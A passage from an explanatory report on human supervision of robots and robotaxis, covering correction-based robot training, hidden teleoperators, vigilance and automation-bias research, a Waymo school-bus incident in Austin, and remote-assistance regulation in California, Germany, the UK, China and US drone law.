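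A small drop in a robot's success rate per step can greatly reduce the share of chores it finishes alone. If it succeeds at 99 per cent of steps in the laboratory and 97 per cent in a stranger's kitchen, the share of 20-step chores it finishes alone drops from 82 to 54 per cent. An average over many homes could also fail to show that the robot hardly works at all in a few of them, perhaps because of dim light or glossy worktops, and that those families would need most of the help.

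### How a correction becomes training data

When a robot fails, a person's correction can also teach it, as Amin and colleagues describe. Suppose a robot making espresso pushes the metal filter holder against the machine at the wrong angle. An expert who is watching takes over, turns the holder until it locks, and lets the robot continue.

The computer records the camera images, joint positions and every command, and marks which commands came from the person. At the end, someone labels the whole attempt a success or a failure. These labels train a second network, called a value function, to predict how many more time steps the robot needs to finish the task. The predictions are negative, so −100 means 100 steps to go, and failed attempts get a very low value.

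The program then works out whether each stretch of movement went better or worse than expected. This is its advantage:

*A* = *R* + *V*(later) − *V*(now)

where *V* is the value function's prediction and *R* is the cost of the time spent, −1 for each step. Suppose the prediction is −100 at first and −40 after 50 steps. The advantage is −50 − 40 + 100 = 10, so the robot has gained time. If the later prediction is −80 because the holder has slipped, the advantage is −30.

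Movements whose advantage exceeds a set threshold get the label "positive", and the rest get "negative". Human corrections always get "positive". The policy then trains on all the movements, with the label as an extra input. When the robot goes back to work, engineers set the label to "positive" so that the policy produces movements like those that went well. The cycle can then repeat.

Corrections are valuable because they come from situations where the robot itself fails. A demonstrator who always lines up the holder properly never shows how to free one that has jammed. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of training data for robots, describes clothes-folding experiments in which extra demonstrations helped less and less while corrections kept improving the policy.

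But human corrections aren't always good. Amin and colleagues admit that taking over disrupts the robot's work, that the quality of corrections varies even among experts, and that corrections don't teach subtle things such as speed. Humanoids make this worse because the operator has to control more joints. For this reason, *ROVE* (2026) treats corrections on humanoids as a mixture of good and bad. It cites research in which a mismatch between the operator's hand and the robot's at the moment of takeover caused a sudden jump. A system that labels every correction as positive would also learn the jump.

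Teaching the robot also takes a lot of work. In each of two rounds, Amin and colleagues collected 600 autonomous attempts at the box task and 360 with corrections. At up to ten minutes each, the 720 corrected attempts could have taken an expert as much as 120 hours. Other people labelled the results and reset the objects between attempts. Some tasks don't need corrections. The T-shirt policy improved from its own practice alone, and people only set up and judged the attempts.

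### The people who wear the headsets

Much of the human work happens before a robot reaches a customer, so intervention counts don't include it. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that the first version of Figure's control software learned from about 500 hours of teleoperation. That is about three months of full-time work for one person. Physical Intelligence's model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, and one person working full-time would need about five years to produce each 10,000 hours.

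Operating a robot can be very dull. Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes Fernando Flores, who can spend eight hours a day using a robot to pour the same cup of coffee. The work also takes skill. Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain* reports that operators at a robot event needed intensive training but got no credit for it, and stood where the crowd couldn't see them. In a race at the same event, four engineers worked around one humanoid, two holding a frame in case it fell and two steering.

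In February 2026, some outlets attributed similar findings to an "MIT report". DonanımHaber's *Robotları Kontrol Eden İnsan Operatörler Gizleniyor!*, a Turkish article, credits the university with a comprehensive study of hidden operators. Despite its headline, DigiconAsia's *Academic report reveals hidden human labor in humanoid-robot demos* (2026) gives its source as an investigation published in MIT Technology Review on 23 February. The original is therefore journalism from a magazine the university owns, not a study by its researchers.

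DonanımHaber's claim that hidden operators are widespread across the industry goes further than the evidence it presents. A magazine investigation can establish that particular companies used them, but not what share of demonstrations involve them unless somebody has counted. The individual cases are still informative. For example, Tesla's workers wore motion-capture suits and headsets for hours-long shifts to produce training data for Optimus.

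### Is teleoperation temporary?

1X presents teleoperation as a short-term way to collect the data that will make NEO autonomous. Unitree has told its customers something similar, according to BGR. If the companies are right, operators should intervene less often as the robots learn.

In the laboratory, robot arms can need less help as they learn a task. In HIL-SERL, a method that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published in 2024, people corrected a robot arm while it practised tasks such as fitting computer parts. They stepped in often at first and hardly at all by the end of training, which took between one and two and a half hours for most tasks. This fall was measured, but each policy learned only one task, in front of the same table.

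How much help falls also depends on how researchers measure it. *UniIntervene++* (2026) counts the steps during which a person controls the robot. By that measure, three two-second corrections equal one six-second takeover, although the three interruptions are worse for an operator who has other robots to look after.

The evidence from factories consists of company claims rather than measurements. Embodied AI (2026), a Swiss company, says that a person controls its new humanoid, AIR, from the first shift of each job, and that the robot typically takes over within a month. The operator then stays available for anything the robot hasn't encountered before, so even by the company's account, the robot still needs an operator after continuous teleoperation ends.

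New tasks also keep bringing operators back. Suppose a company gives its robots one new task every month, and each task takes up an equal share of their time. A task needs an operator all the time in its first month and 2 per cent of the time afterwards. After a year, operators are in control for about 10 per cent of the robots' time, and after two years for about 6 per cent. The company still employs operators, even though each task needs one full-time for only a month. If it adds tasks faster, the operators' share can stay level or rise even as the software improves.

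No public data track how much remote help home robots need over time. 1X should be able to produce such data, because owners book every session with a remote operator. The most useful figure would be monthly operator hours per robot, for robots that have stayed in the same homes since delivery. An average over all customers could rise simply because many new ones had joined, or fall because owners had tired of booking sessions and were doing the chores themselves.

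## How well do remote supervisors catch a robot's mistakes?

Human help makes a robot safer only if the person notices its mistakes or correctly answers the software's requests for help. No robotaxi company is known to publish how often its remote staff make mistakes. Even a low error rate would matter at these companies' scale. Waymo's staffing figures would allow 70,000 to 700,000 answers a week, so an error rate of one in a thousand would mean 70 to 700 wrong answers, though most would presumably do no harm. The public evidence on how such errors arise comes mainly from laboratory experiments, a 2015 robot competition and events on one morning in Austin.

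### Watching for something that rarely happens

In 1948 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth published a test inspired by wartime radar operators, who tended to miss faint signals late in their watch. He had 25 men watch a blank dial for two hours while a pointer moved round it in small steps, one each second. The pointer made a double step twelve times in each half-hour, and the men had to press a key each time it did. They missed about 16 per cent of the double steps in the first half-hour and 26 to 28 per cent in each of the other three.

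Psychologists call this kind of sustained attention vigilance. Most of the decline came within the first hour, so people can start missing things well before they are exhausted. A robot is more interesting to watch than a dial, and alarms detect some problems, but following a reliable robot through its cameras is much the same job.

People also miss more targets in short tasks when the targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching cluttered pictures for a tool missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. Supervisors who answer robots' requests all day don't have to stare at a quiet screen, but they may well miss the rare "yes" to a question whose right answer is nearly always "no".

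### Called in halfway through

Mica Endsley, an American engineer, defined situation awareness as noticing what is around you, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. A remote agent who connects to a car when a request arrives has to do all three from a screen in a few seconds.

Eriksson and Stanton measured a simpler handover in 2017. In a simulator, 26 drivers sat in a car that drove itself at 70 miles an hour and occasionally prompted them to take back the wheel in non-emergency conditions. The median driver took 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 if they had been reading, and the slowest took nearly 26. Drivers can also have the wheel well before they understand the traffic. Remote staff would probably need longer because they aren't already in the car, though they usually deal with one that has slowed down or stopped.

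Some mistakes happen too quickly for a remote supervisor to intervene. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from the American agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a Waymo travelling at 17 miles an hour in Santa Monica when a nine-year-old ran out from between queuing cars. The car braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. A remote agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, but nobody could have stepped in early enough to prevent the collision.

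### Trusting the machine's version

People who work with a reliable computer tend to stop checking it, which researchers call automation bias. In 1999 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flight task. All the students had gauges that were always right, and half also had a computer that monitored the gauges and recommended actions. Students with the computer noticed only 59 per cent of the events it failed to report, compared with 97 per cent among students without it. When the computer recommended something wrong, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

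The percentages won't carry over to professionals, who have more at stake on the job than students do in a simulator. But remote assistance often involves the same kind of task. Motional's car sends its remote agent a description of the scene and a proposed plan. The agent can approve these quickly, but has to check beyond the description to discover that it is wrong.

### What a camera leaves out

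A flat picture doesn't show distance directly, so a small box nearby can fill the same part of the screen as a large one further away. A remote operator can't lean sideways to tell them apart.

In the final of the DARPA Robotics Challenge in June 2015, robots had up to an hour to complete tasks that included driving a car, getting out, opening a door, turning a valve, cutting a hole in a wall and climbing stairs. The operators could not see the robots directly, and DARPA deliberately limited the data they received. A study of 20 teams, led for DARPA by the firm Boston Engineering, found that all 20 used camera pictures and 19 also had a three-dimensional cloud of measured points. An operator could rotate this cloud on the screen to see, for example, how close the robot's shoulder was to the door frame.

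Many teams could also rehearse a movement with a simulated robot before the real one made it. Boston Engineering found that highly trained teams that did so were more than 2.5 times as successful at completing tasks as those that did not. The finding is observational, so the stronger teams may simply have had time to build better displays. Because nearly every team had depth data, the comparison measures the value of rehearsing more than the value of depth data.

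There is less evidence on sound. An operator without a microphone feed can't hear a straining motor or a shout from behind the robot. According to *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, some teams turned danger readings into audio warnings, but nobody measured how much the warnings helped.

### Months of practice, and still mistakes

Atkeson and colleagues asked the teams what had gone wrong. Operators on all of the top six teams had made major errors, which led to a fall, a failed task, or a reset or long delay. The researchers had entered the contest believing that the robots were the problem, but came away believing that the operators were, even though the operators were also responsible for much of the good performance.

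They blame time pressure for many of the errors. They argue that no robot moved fast enough to lose its balance through speed alone, but that hurrying made the people careless. Carnegie Mellon University was involved in two teams, which allows a rough comparison. The operators of CHIMP, a robot that was not supposed to be at risk of falling, tried for a fast time. CHIMP fell, and its two runs differed greatly. The other team, WPI-CMU, told its operators not to rush. Its two-legged robot never fell, and it finished its first run about 30 seconds before the time limit.

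A comparison of two teams with different robots can't settle the matter, and Atkeson and his co-authors mostly belonged to the careful team. The teams also volunteered their own explanations. Software bugs caused falls or other trouble for at least three teams, including Atkeson's, and a bad screen layout can cause what gets called "operator error". Atkeson and his co-authors partly acknowledge this when they suggest that the best interface might be a large green "go" button and a much larger red "stop" button.

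Still, these operators had practised for months, many on software they had helped write, and they made serious mistakes within an hour. Driving a humanoid through a mock disaster is much harder than telling a car which lane is coned off, but people doing the easier job probably make mistakes too.

### What experience changes

Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) tested supervision more directly in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*. They recruited 27 people from Monash University and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Eleven were novices, eleven knew some robotics but not this system, and five were experienced. Each watched, on the same kind of screen that CSIRO's team had used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, as a simulated tracked robot explored four tunnels.

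The robot's movements came from a recording, so every participant saw the same events. At a chosen point in each tunnel, the robot got stuck or made a poor choice. Participants could step in once per tunnel by placing a waypoint for the robot to drive to. The run then stopped, and the researchers simulated what would have happened next. They timed each intervention relative to the moment when the robot had been stuck for ten seconds.

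Novices stepped in significantly earlier than both other groups. They reacted to obvious signs, such as a robot that had stopped near a wall, while experienced people gave it time to free itself. Expertise accounted for about 10 per cent of the variation in timing that other factors didn't explain (partial η² = 0.10, p = 0.006). The tunnel had a larger effect, at 31 per cent.

Most people, whatever their experience, placed the waypoint close to the robot. Experienced operators pointed the robot away from the trouble, while the others often misjudged the angle and, in one tunnel, sent it into the narrow passage where it got stuck. After a novice intervened, the robot did not explore significantly more ground than it would have alone (p = 0.13). Interventions by the other two groups did improve on the robot's own performance.

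In the third tunnel, the robot kept moving but chose a long passage it had already explored over a short one it hadn't. Only a few participants noticed, and the robot covered more ground alone than with human help. This is only one tunnel, but it is the most worrying result for remote monitoring, because participants were good at spotting a robot that had stopped but not one that kept moving while doing the wrong thing. Waymo's cars failed in a similar way when they drove into closed freeway lanes at normal speed.

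Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of their skill. On a ten-point scale, novices rated their confidence in their interventions at 7.0 and experienced operators at 6.8, while the group with intermediate experience, which outperformed the novices, rated theirs at 4.2. Only 19 of the 27 participants answered this question.

Jiang and colleagues also asked who should start the exchange, and most participants wanted the robot to ask for help. The paper doesn't give the count, but its test statistic (χ² = 12.67) fits 16 or 17 of the 27 participants, if the test compared three answers against an even split. Novices seemed to want this most, but the difference between the groups wasn't significant. This is only a preference, and the study didn't test whether people did better when the robot asked.

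Besides having only five experts, the study has two weaknesses. Each person could step in only once, so nobody could correct a bad waypoint. The reported degrees of freedom also suggest that the analysis treated the 108 runs as independent, although each person contributed four. That would make the differences between groups look more certain than they are.

### One word from Novi, Michigan

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) uses video to reconstruct what happened next. The street has two through-lanes in each direction and no central divider. It was daylight and the weather was clear. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out, and Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped. An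 empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo's software sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed the bus on the Waymo's side of the road. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and there was no crash.

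So this supervisor didn't miss a robot's mistake. The car had stopped correctly, and the human answer led it to break the law.

The reason is still unknown. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that the passing cars prompted the Waymo's question. The NTSB gives the same order of events but doesn't say that one caused the other. If The Star is right, the software became less certain of its correct reading of the bus because other drivers were passing illegally. The agent may also have inferred from the moving traffic that nobody had to stop.

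The question was poorly worded because it asks two things, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on, and "No" could answer either. Investigators can't tell from the log alone which one the agent got wrong. The NTSB hasn't published what the agent's screen showed or how long the agent looked at it.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether the agent held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection delivered outdated information. Neither is likely to explain the mistake. Waymo lets staff work without an American licence at its overseas centres, which employ half of its agents, but the NTSB says this agent was in Michigan. The car had stopped for the signals before it asked the agent, and the arms were still out when it drove on, so "No" was presumably wrong the whole time, even if the connection was slow. The office also asks why the car followed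 the advice, which is a better question.

Waymo had already recalled its software over school buses, for a fault that apparently didn't involve agents. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped or slowed for a bus, then drove on because the software determined that they were in the bus's way. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the Austin case. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, says the regulator decided in November 2026 to investigate whether that fix was adequate. According to NHTSA's *Effectiveness of recall remedy for Waymo AVs passing stopped school buses* (2026), most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix. Neither source gives the number of incidents in which an agent had answered a question, so the Austin case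 could be isolated or one of several.

The NTSB appears to have published no further findings by mid-November 2026. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported in January that the investigation could take 12 to 14 months. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* gives an estimate of 12 to 24 months.

### What the car can reject

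All seven companies assured the senator that their software would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi wouldn't act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". The senator's office takes the Austin case as a reason to doubt this. As with the cones at roadworks, the software can reject dangerous advice only if its own evidence shows the danger.

Physical dangers are the easiest to check, in other robots as well as cars. In the DARPA contest, WPI-CMU's software estimated the forces between the robot and its surroundings. When the robot pushed too hard with a drill and began to tip itself over, the software froze it, giving the operator time to bring it back into balance. *No Falls, No Resets* (Atkeson, Babu and colleagues) describes such checks as central to the team's strategy and reports that they prevented several falls.

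In Austin the lane past the bus was presumably clear, so a collision check would not have stopped the car. Waymo's recall report similarly says in the company's defence that the sensors for avoiding people and collisions kept working while its cars drove past buses. But the law requires drivers to wait because a child may step out from a spot that neither a driver nor a sensor can see. The state of the bus's signals was the only possible reason to reject the remote supervisor's answer, and the software had requested help because it needed to know that state.

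Even then, the software needn't treat the answer as final. Let *p* be its own estimate, before it asks, that the signals are on, and *e* the share of cases in which agents get this question wrong. After a "no", the chance that the signals are on all the same is

P(on | "no") = *pe* / (*pe* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *e*))

| Software's own estimate that signals are on | Agents wrong 1 time in 20 | Agents wrong 1 time in 100 |
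|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 1% |
| 90% | 32% | 8% |
| 99% | 84% | 50% |

A car that detected the signals with 90 per cent confidence should therefore stay where it is after a single "no", even from a very good agent, because waiting takes a minute and driving on by mistake could kill a child. Waymo hasn't published the car's actual confidence. The formula also assumes that people and software err independently. Low sun on the lights could mislead both, which would make the true risk higher than in the table.

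Information from outside the car, such as lists of planned roadworks, would help more than a better calculation. Koopman points out that Waymo could have used online bus-tracking services to keep its cars away from school buses.

### Training, breaks and second opinions

Training has the most evidence behind it, though none of that evidence comes from robotaxi agents. Boston Engineering links training to success in the DARPA Robotics Challenge final. Practicing varied tasks probably matters more than repetition. *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC) Using Human-Machine Teamwork to Perform Disaster Response* (2017), from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, lists practice courses for the contest's earlier virtual round that had steeper hills than the actual course, a heavier hose connector and a valve on the other side. The institute's team won the virtual round and came second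 in the final, but one team's success can't show that the practice was the reason.

Training also seems to reduce some errors more than others. When Skitka and her colleagues repeated their flight experiment in 2000, they warned some participants about automation bias. Those participants followed wrong advice less often but missed just as many events that the computer had failed to report. This suggests that training can make a robot company's agents more critical of a proposed plan, but that catching hazards the robot doesn't report requires a better detector.

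There is good experimental evidence that breaks help people who watch screens. Mackworth's men kept up their early performance when they alternated half an hour at the dial with half an hour of rest. A company could copy this by rotating staff between monitoring and other work, which avoids paying two people to fill one monitoring position. A two-hour test doesn't measure fatigue over a full shift or at night.

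Short tasks should protect agents against the decline in vigilance that Mackworth found, since a request that takes a few seconds doesn't require long watching. But they make the problem of missing context worse, because each request shows the agent a new street. Letting the agent rewind the video, as Waymo does, is a sensible remedy only if the agent has time to use it, and an agent with a full queue will be tempted to skip it.

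Two agents who look at the same poor picture and read the same ambiguous question don't err independently. If each errs once in a hundred answers, both will be wrong more often than the once in 10,000 expected from independent errors. In the 2000 experiment, two-person crews working side by side missed as many unreported events, and followed as much wrong advice, as people working alone. A second agent who hasn't seen the first answer, and who gets a plainer question such as "are the red lights flashing?", might do better, but this hasn't been shown. It would add little work if the company required a second answer only before a car passes something like a school bus.

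Companies could also test their agents on the job. Airport security services already insert fake images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that their screeners check. A robotaxi company could send its agents recorded scenes for which it knows the right answer, including plenty of buses with their lights on. Agents would then see more cases where the right answer is "yes", which are otherwise rare, and the company could measure *e* for each kind of question.

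## How much supervision does the law require?

Lawmakers have mostly left such tests to the companies. As of November 2026, most rules for driverless vehicles require a person whom the vehicle or the emergency services can reach. Few require anyone to watch the vehicle, and few limit how many vehicles one person can supervise.

| Rules | Must a person watch? | Robots per person | Who may do the work | What the authorities receive |
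|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, driverless cars | No, but staff must answer emergency crews within 30 seconds | No limit | Remote drivers need a clean record and, from July 2028, must be in the US | Crashes, mileage, system failures, immobilised cars |
| US federal, road vehicles | No general rule | No limit | No general rule | Crashes |
| Germany | No, but someone must be able to approve manoeuvres and switch off the driving function | No fixed number | Technically qualified people with a driving licence | Number and times of approved manoeuvres, on request |
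| United Kingdom | No | None in the Act | Staff of a licensed operator | Safety information, with details left to regulations |
| China, driverless taxis | A remote safety operator must be on duty | Three in the 2023 national guide, more since | Trained safety operators | Data on crashes and failures |
| US, small drones (ordinary rule) | Yes, by eye | One | A certified remote pilot | Accidents with serious injury or costly damage |
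| EU, self-driving machinery | Not all the time, but the link must be active | No limit | No set qualification | No routine count |

### A person within reach

Germany added the supervisor's job to its Road Traffic Act in 2021, under the name technical supervision. Under the Act, the car must be able to drive without anyone steering or permanently monitoring it. If it could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must put itself in a minimal risk condition, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor enough data to judge the proposal. This closely resembles Barbara Wendling's example of the double-parked vehicle, where a person has to decide whether the car may cross the line. The supervisor must also be able to switch off the driving function at any time, and must contact the passengers when the car has stopped itself.

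The car has to refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger people, but remote advice can be illegal and still look physically safe, as it did with the school bus in Austin.

A German ordinance of 2022 requires the supervisor to have a driving licence and either an engineering degree or a comparable technical qualification. The experiments by Jiang and colleagues give some support for preferring experienced people, but the experience that helped was practice with robots, which a degree in mechanical engineering doesn't guarantee.

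Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". A car that depends on a remote employee ready to stop it immediately would therefore not count as self-driving. For trips with no responsible person on board, a licensed operator must detect and respond to problems. The Act leaves staffing and qualifications to later regulations, and the government planned to have the whole system running in the second half of 2027.

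### What California requires

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules in April 2026. California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), the January draft of those rules, distinguishes remote assistants from remote drivers and counts anyone who performs even part of the driving task in real time as a driver. Under the draft, a remote driver must have held a licence for three years, with no more than one violation point and no at-fault crash that injured someone. They must also have no conviction for drink- or drug-driving in the past ten years.

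For remote assistance, the company mainly has to describe how its own system works. Its permit application includes a safety case, a documented argument that the cars are safe enough. The safety case has to describe what triggers a request for help, how quickly staff respond, what they can see, and the average and maximum latency. The company must also describe how it tested that its operations can cope with those delays. The department doesn't set a latency limit, so two companies could pass with very different latencies.

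Companies must also answer emergency crews within 30 seconds, and tell their cars to leave an area within two minutes of an electronic order from local officials, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The 30-second rule took effect in July 2026. It would have made the 53-minute wait during the San Francisco power failure a clear violation. But it covers only the call, so a company that answers in time complies with it even if it then takes half an hour to move the car.

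In August 2025, a driverless car was stranded near a grass fire, and a highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get into it and move it, according to the Office of Senator Cortese's *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*. SB 1246, a state law signed on 30 September 2026, addresses such delays. From July 2028, companies must send a technician immediately after a crash or a request from emergency crews, according to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026).

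An early version of the bill required the technician to arrive within ten minutes. Opponents quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246* (2026) replied that one California highway has two exits more than 60 miles apart. The final law instead requires the DMV to write guidelines on reasonable response times.

### Licences and staff abroad

SB 1246 changed even more in what it requires of remote staff.

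| Version of SB 1246 | Cars per remote worker | Who must be in the US | Public count of remote interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard in April 2026 | At most 3 | Assistants and drivers | Monthly |
| Heard in June 2026 | At most 5 | Assistants and drivers | Monthly |
| Signed in September 2026 | No limit | Drivers only | None |

The early versions also required every remote assistant to hold a California driving licence. The bill's supporters argued that this would ensure assistants knew local traffic law, and that staff in the United States would have shorter delays. The Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026) objected that people have to live in California to get one, so the rule would also shut out workers in Arizona or Michigan. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected to giving assistants and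 drivers the same duties because their tasks are very different.

The final law follows that distinction. A remote driver must be in the United States and hold a licence valid for driving in California, but a remote assistant can be anywhere. Waymo describes all its remote staff as assistants, so it can keep using its centres in the Philippines. Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that the agents there hold Philippine licences, pass drug tests and an English test, and retrain every six months. They also learn the local road rules of the American cities they serve.

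A foreign licence is weak evidence that an agent will give bad advice, and the agent who gave the wrong answer in Austin was in Michigan. The security argument for keeping staff in the country is stronger. In a letter to the companies, the Office of Senator Markey warned that hostile actors could physically take over an overseas centre and gain "driver-like control" of thousands of vehicles. The software can refuse advice, which limits what they could do, but they could still block a city's streets by falsely telling many cars to stay put.

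Legal protection from fatigue also depends on whether a remote worker counts as an assistant or a driver. In California, a remote driver of a heavy truck has the same limits on working hours as a driver in the cab. Those limits don't apply to Aurora's assistants, because they can't drive. Interiano wrote that they work 12-hour day or night shifts with breaks. May Mobility's agents get ten minutes off after every 75 minutes of work. Both arrangements are legal, and no public data show whether agents are more accurate under one than the other.

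### Should the law fix a ratio?

In December 2023, China's transport ministry issued a trial guide that let fully driverless taxis operate in approved areas with remote safety operators, provided there was at least one operator for every three cars. This requirement was later loosened, but the newsletter quoted by Human Progress doesn't name the text that changed it. Pony.ai's ratio of one operator to 20 cars by early 2025 suggests that the original requirement either went out of date quickly or was cautious to begin with.

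Supporters of a minimum ratio of supervisors to cars want a rule that an inspector can check by counting both. Checking a rule about response times requires the company's own logs, and an inspector who visits on a quiet day learns little about how fast staff would respond during a power failure. A ratio also forces companies to pay for spare staff, whom they otherwise have good reason to cut.

The San Francisco power failure shows the difference this could make. If 600 cars were on the road, which is a rough estimate, their requests would have kept 60 people busy. With one person per five cars, 120 people would have been on duty, enough to answer every request with capacity to spare. With one person per 20 cars, there would have been 30, and a backlog would have built up.

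But on an ordinary day most of the 120 would have nothing to do. Waymo had perhaps 1,200 to 1,600 cars driving at once in early 2026, so a ratio of one to five across its fleet would have required 240 to 320 people on duty instead of about 70. A fixed ratio also requires the same number of people even if a company makes its cars request help less often, as Waymo did after the power failure. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, which represents the companies, told the Assembly committee that ratios should not be set in statute, and that the state should first see how the 30-second rule works.

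The research behind the bill's number doesn't settle the question either. The Assembly committee cites a study by Bogg and Birrell in which people supervised best with about five automated vehicles and could handle up to nine for short periods. With only three, they tended to micromanage and mistake normal driving for a fault. This is evidence against the bill's original limit of three, and against China's. But the participants were monitoring vehicles, while the load on Waymo's agents depends on how many requests the cars make and how long each one lasts.

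A ratio is also hard to check. The committee pointed out that nobody outside Waymo knew how many of its 3,000 cars were operating at any given time. An inspector needs that number and a rule for whether a car charging in a depot counts as operating.

The final law replaces the ratio with a requirement for enough communications capacity to handle the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions. How strict this is depends on what "maximum" means. If it means the number of sessions 800 cars would need in a power failure, companies will need large reserves. If it means the most sessions a company's current staff can handle, every company already complies.

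### Should companies publish how often people help?

SB 1246 no longer includes the ratio or the count of interventions. Companies will instead send the DMV quarterly data on crashes, obstructions, immobilised cars and their technicians' response times, and the department will publish summaries.

The count of stops that the state's utilities commission collects is still a better guide to how often robotaxis get help than the number of immobilised cars, which the January draft defines narrowly. Under the draft, a car is immobilised if it has stopped in a traffic lane and cannot go on until someone retrieves it or drives it away, on the spot or remotely. A car that waits ten minutes for advice and then moves off by itself doesn't count. Of Waymo's 1,593 stops during the power failure, at most 63 would have met that definition.

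May Mobility gave the lack of a common standard as a reason for withholding its rate of remote sessions, but a regulator could set one. Germany has already done so for one kind of help. Its Act requires the vehicle's keeper to store the number and times of the manoeuvres that a supervisor approved, and to give them to the federal vehicle authority on request. The public doesn't see the figures, but the authority can compare one company with another.

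A company that has to publish how often its cars request help can improve that figure by making them request it less, even when they need it. This is a better argument against publication than the ones the companies made. Publishing crashes and traffic violations alongside the requests would make the problem easier to spot. The utilities commission's count is less vulnerable to this because, as long as the commission's wording applies, it includes any car that stands still for two minutes, whether or not the car requested help.

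### The industry's own standard

Without a legal standard, companies point to a best practice for remote assistance that they helped write. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group run by an affiliate of SAE International, published it in 2023. Interiano wrote that Aurora led the effort to create its definitions. The document excludes remote assistants from the driving task and covers their training and how they should respond to a request.

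In 2025 Waymo had the certification firm TÜV SÜD audit its remote assistance against this document. According to Waymo's letter, the auditors spent several days at one of its centres watching training and daily work. They also judged whether staff were giving assistance or driving remotely. Waymo reported that it passed and believes it was the first company to undergo such an audit.

The audit is useful evidence that someone outside the company has seen the agents at work and agrees with its account of their role, but much weaker evidence that the agents give the right answers. An auditor can confirm that every agent passed a certification test without measuring how often certified agents are wrong, and Waymo's summary gives no error rate. The wrong answer about the school bus came the following January. The public would learn more if the auditor tested agents with recorded scenes and published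 the results, but nothing in the present arrangement seems to require this.

### Washington has proposals, not rules

No general federal rule covers remote assistance in the United States. NHTSA, the road safety regulator, collects crash reports and can demand a recall when a car's behaviour is dangerous. It can also attach conditions when it exempts an unusual vehicle from its design standards, as it did for Zoox's robotaxi, which has no steering wheel. Zoox wrote to the senator that its exemption expressly permits remote guidance and comes with training and reporting requirements, so the agency can apparently regulate remote staff, at least through individual exemptions.

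In July 2026 NHTSA told developers that it saw "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles getting in the way of police and other emergency crews. The Department of Transportation followed in September with a national strategy that creates no new duties, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). A House bill would give the agency two years to set minimum standards for dealing with emergency crews, but no action on it is expected in this Congress, according to the same article.

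Senator Markey announced a broader bill in March. According to the Office of Senator Markey (2026), the bill would set standards for where remote staff work, their qualifications and the latency of their links, and require companies to report on their operations. He appears not to have introduced it by mid-November. In an earlier investigation, his office argued that the standards should depend on how the car operates, and be stricter for a car with nobody on board than for one with a safety driver. This would avoid some of the problems with a single ratio. In January, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) explained that another of his bills, the AV Safety Data Act, would require companies to report mileage, injuries and unplanned stoppages.

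Congress could also remove existing rules. In February, a House committee voted 12 to 11 to advance the SELF DRIVE Act, which would set federal rules for driverless vehicles and limit state rules (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). The version that the California Senate's analysts read would have overridden all state and local laws on the subject. If a similar text passed, companies might never have to comply with SB 1246. A separate transport bill would create the first federal framework for driverless trucks, according to *Bill establishing federal rules for driverless trucks* (Cannon, 2026).

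### Drones: one pilot, one aircraft, many exceptions

American drone law starts from the opposite position to the road rules. Under the ordinary rules for small drones (Part 107), a certified pilot has to keep the drone in sight and may fly only one at a time. A delivery company can't work within those limits, so it has to ask the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for permission to exceed them. Wing received such permission for one pilot to oversee up to 32 aircraft. The FAA can adjust the number to a company's record and equipment, which a statute can't easily do, but every company has to apply separately.

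In August 2025 the FAA proposed a standing rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight, called Part 108. Under the proposal, the company would take over most of the responsibility that now rests on the individual pilot. It would appoint an operations supervisor for the whole service and flight coordinators to oversee the aircraft, and these people wouldn't need a pilot's certificate. A delivery company with the simpler of two kinds of approval could have up to 100 drones in operation. That is a limit on the size of the fleet, and it would apply whether the company had two coordinators or 20. (These are the terms of the proposal, and a final rule can differ.)

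### Factory robots and humanoids

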